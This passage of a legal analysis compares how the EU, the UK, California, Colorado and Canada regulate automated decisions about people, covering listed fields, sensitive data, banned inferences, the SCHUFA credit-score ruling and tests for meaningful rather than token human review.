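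These rules were due to apply in August 2026. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that an amending regulation has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives medical devices as an example of such products.

Even in a listed field, the Act covers only "AI systems", which infer from their inputs how to produce an output. Its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging formula and MiDAS's comparison of wage figures could probably have operated outside the Act, even though reclaiming benefits is one of its listed uses. Canada's directive, by contrast, explicitly covers rule-based systems.

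The ICO's draft guidance leaves some room for a similar argument in the UK. It says that software makes no decision of its own when it only applies a simple rule that a person set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A welfare agency might claim that an averaging formula is such a rule. The better reading is that the formula does make a decision, because it estimates something about the claimant, whereas the card reader doesn't evaluate the customer.

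American states also list fields, but their lists differ. California's new privacy regulations cover decisions about financial services, housing, education, work and health care, according to Taft's *Reminder* (2026). Colorado's SB 26-189 adds insurance, essential government services and public benefits (Duane Morris, 2026). Many states' health insurance rules, such as those that let only physicians deny treatment, apply to one field and one outcome.

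California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, is narrower still. It covers discipline and dismissal, but not hiring, promotion or pay. The National Law Review notes that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025. That bill would also have required employers to tell workers in advance about software used for many other employment decisions, and Newsom objected that this would burden businesses using even innocuous tools. SB 947, which he signed on 30 September 2026, requires notice only after an employer has relied primarily on software to discipline or dismiss someone.

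### Kind of data

In the UK, the kind of data used now determines whether the law allows or prohibits significant, fully automated decisions by default. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits them by default whatever the data. The EU's Court of Justice called Article 22 a prohibition in principle in 2023, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

The European Commission's *Are there restrictions on the use of automated decision-making?* lists three exceptions that let an organisation automate a significant decision: the automation is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity or religion, the organisation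 needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Parliaments can therefore allow a good deal of automation by passing laws, and the Commission gives rules against tax evasion as an example.

The contract exception depends on the meaning of "necessary", which the Commission interprets as there being no other way to achieve the same goal. Automated lending would seldom qualify on this reading, because a bank can usually ask an employee to consider a loan. Yet the Commission gives an online loan application as an example of the exception, and then says the bank must review the algorithm's decision before telling the customer.

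In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. In an interview in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Vorniceanu, 2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) objects that companies could justify automation simply because their business model depended on it. That seems right, though the stricter reading, under which automation isn't necessary if a person could decide, would deny a quick answer to customers who want one.

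National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, resisted the change. Their first draft removed it, according to netzpolitik.org's *Datenschutz-Reform*, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the removal. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a presidency note from June, summarises the GDPR amendments still under discussion and includes none on automated decisions. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

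The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. A June draft from two of its committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Rudl expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations between the two institutions cannot begin until it does. Article 22 therefore remains unchanged for now.

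The UK already made it easier to automate decisions when it replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes this as a shift from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. An organisation may now automate significant decisions if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data. It must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

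The stricter rule still applies to automated decisions based even partly on sensitive data. A UK lender that decides automatically using income and past repayments needs the safeguards but no special reason to automate. If it also uses medical records, either the applicant must explicitly consent, or the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law and also meet a condition of substantial public interest.

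A rejected loan applicant in London has much the same remedies as one in Paris, but the London lender no longer has to fit the decision into one of three exceptions before automating it. The loss of that restriction matters most to the many people who never use their remedies.

Rules about sensitive data work better against direct use than against proxies. It is easier to check whether a lender's model has a field for ethnicity than to establish whether its use of postcodes counts as using data about ethnicity.

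The ICO still labels its guidance on the new articles a draft. It published the text on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. The guidance's examples and criteria may change, but the statutory definitions it quotes are already law.

### Kind of inference

A legislature can also prohibit software from drawing certain conclusions, even if a human makes the final decision. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain biometric inferences. It also prohibits using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or assessing personality traits.

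In Article 22 of the GDPR, "solely" describes how a decision was made, while in Article 5 of the EU AI Act it describes the evidence used. If police software flags a man as a likely burglar because of his address, debts and type of car, an officer can't make the prediction lawful by reviewing and signing it. Article 5's ban doesn't apply to software that supports a person's assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. For example, if a witness saw the man leaving a burgled house, the police could use software to help assess his involvement.

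This comes close to the principle that a person should be able to avoid punishment by obeying the law. Obeying the law won't stop the software from flagging the man, because none of its inputs depends on whether he commits burglaries.

The EU AI Act's ban on predicting crime solely from profiling (Article 5) probably doesn't cover tools such as COMPAS, because they use criminal records. Annex III separately lists police tools that estimate the risk of reoffending and don't rely solely on profiling, which suggests that legislators meant to regulate such tools without banning them all. It is unclear how much a prediction must depend on facts about past crimes to escape the ban.

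California restricts some inferences about workers. Under SB 947, an employer may not use an automated system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights, or to punish them for doing so. Software that identified employees likely to join a union could fall under this rule even before a manager acted on the results. The National Law Review reports that Newsom signed a separate law in the same session restricting workplace monitoring tools that predict employees' emotional states.

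### Degree of automation and the token human

Green and Wagner warned that an organisation can escape a law on fully automated decisions by adding a token human reviewer. This takes little staff time. Suppose a company's software makes 20,000 hiring decisions a year. A recruiter who spends five minutes reviewing each one needs about 1,670 hours, while one who clicks "approve" after five seconds needs about 28. If the law applied only to decisions made without any human involvement, it would not cover the company in either case.

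Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by adding a token human reviewer. EU data protection authorities have advised that fabricated human involvement doesn't count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice went further in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, holding that a credit agency's automated score is itself a decision under Article 22 when a lender draws strongly on it to decide whether to grant a loan.

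SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving their poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it made no decisions, because lenders decided whether to grant loans.

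The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused applicants with low scores in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, applicants might not get an explanation from either company, since the bank wouldn't know how the credit agency, SCHUFA, had calculated the score, and SCHUFA wouldn't be responsible for the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR can therefore apply to SCHUFA even if a bank employee signs every refusal.

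The court didn't specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. Following the score in "almost all cases" was enough, but it is less clear whether the ruling would cover a bank that overrode one low score in five. The same reasoning could apply to companies that score job applicants or tenants if their customers nearly always follow the scores.

The UK has written the problem into its statute, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. In the ICO's draft criteria, the person should:

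- review the decision at a point when she can still affect the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects a person to be meaningfully involved in every decision. If an organisation spot-checks one decision in fifty, the other forty-nine have no meaningful human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count. The role of Australia's aged-care assessors would fail this test, because they enter the answers but can't change the funding level. The ICO also expects organisations to record how the person took part.

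California's privacy regulations define human involvement by three requirements. The person must know how to interpret and use the output, must analyse both the output and any other information relevant to the decision, and must have the authority to make or change the decision. A recruiter who is free to reject a score but looks at nothing else would fail the second requirement. According to the evidence on reviewers, this requirement matters most because they catch more mistakes when they have information the software lacks.

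A business that passes the test avoids most of the duties on automated decisions. One that fails has to notify people before using the technology, explain the technology's logic on request, and usually let people opt out. One of the exceptions to the opt-out is for businesses that let people appeal to a qualified person. A business may well prefer offering appeals, because it then has to review only the cases people appeal.

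SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Having a manager click "approve" may avoid that ban, but the employer is still relying "primarily" on the system and must have a person corroborate the output. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the worker that it relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the output.

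The law doesn't define "primarily", so courts will probably have to. But it makes evasion harder by shifting the burden of proof to the employer once someone shows that the employer used such a system for the decision. The employer must then prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

Corroboration may be a weak check, however, because the statute lets the reviewer use either the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files and witness interviews. Suppose software recommends dismissing a driver for twelve late deliveries. A manager opens the delivery log, counts twelve late deliveries and corroborates the result. She never learns that the depot loaded the van late. If the statute had required her to use information from outside the system, she might have asked the driver.

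Workers can't sue directly under SB 947, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. The labour commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. Prosecutors may also seek punitive damages. The National Law Review warns employers that workers may try to bring claims through another California statute that lets employees enforce the labour code.

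Colorado regulates software that "materially influences" a decision, so a company can't avoid the law just by adding a person if the software still has that influence. Canada's directive and the AI Act's high-risk rules also cover software that assists people. Under Colorado's law, a company has 30 days after an adverse decision to explain the role the software played, and the person affected can correct her data and ask for meaningful human review.

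The statute defines that review in more detail than most laws do. The reviewer must have training, authority to change the decision, and access to the main factors behind the output. She must consider relevant primary evidence and "not default to" the system's output. Rules that the state proposed on 11 August 2026 would add that she should be independent of the original decision-maker where feasible, must not use automated decision technology in her review, and must give reasons specific to the evidence.

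The company would also have to record when each review took place, what evidence the reviewer had and why she upheld or changed the result. If the timestamps showed how long each review took, an investigator could spot reviews as quick as those of Cigna's doctors. But the investigator couldn't tell from the timestamps whether a slower reviewer had corrected more mistakes than she introduced, and none of the statutory tests of human involvement measures that.

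The main weakness of Colorado's law is that a company owes human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The National Law Review (2026) gives the example of a job that the employer has already filled, where review might not be reasonable. The job could often be filled before rejected applicants request a review, since they may learn about the software's role up to 30 days after the decision.

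The proposed rules would make the company prove that a review isn't reasonable. The relevant factors include the size and reversibility of the harm, the value of the evidence, the marginal cost of review and the company's capacity. Most of these factors also appear in the calculation behind a deferral rule. Because company size also counts, two people who suffer the same harm could have different rights. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, the rules would presume that review is reasonable unless the company showed that review was impossible or couldn't change the outcome.

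Colorado enacted this law in May 2026 to replace a broader one from 2024, which would have required companies to assess and monitor their systems for discrimination. A federal lawsuit had already challenged the older law, and the US Department of Justice intervened in the case in April. An agreed order of 27 April temporarily stops Colorado's attorney general from enforcing either law. According to Legal 500, the plaintiff must request a preliminary injunction within 28 days after the state adopts its final rules, and the attorney general can't act on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court decides that request.

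For example, if Colorado adopted its rules on 1 January 2027 and the court ruled on 1 April, the attorney general could not pursue violations before 16 April. Companies still have to comply from 1 January because the order doesn't invalidate the statute.
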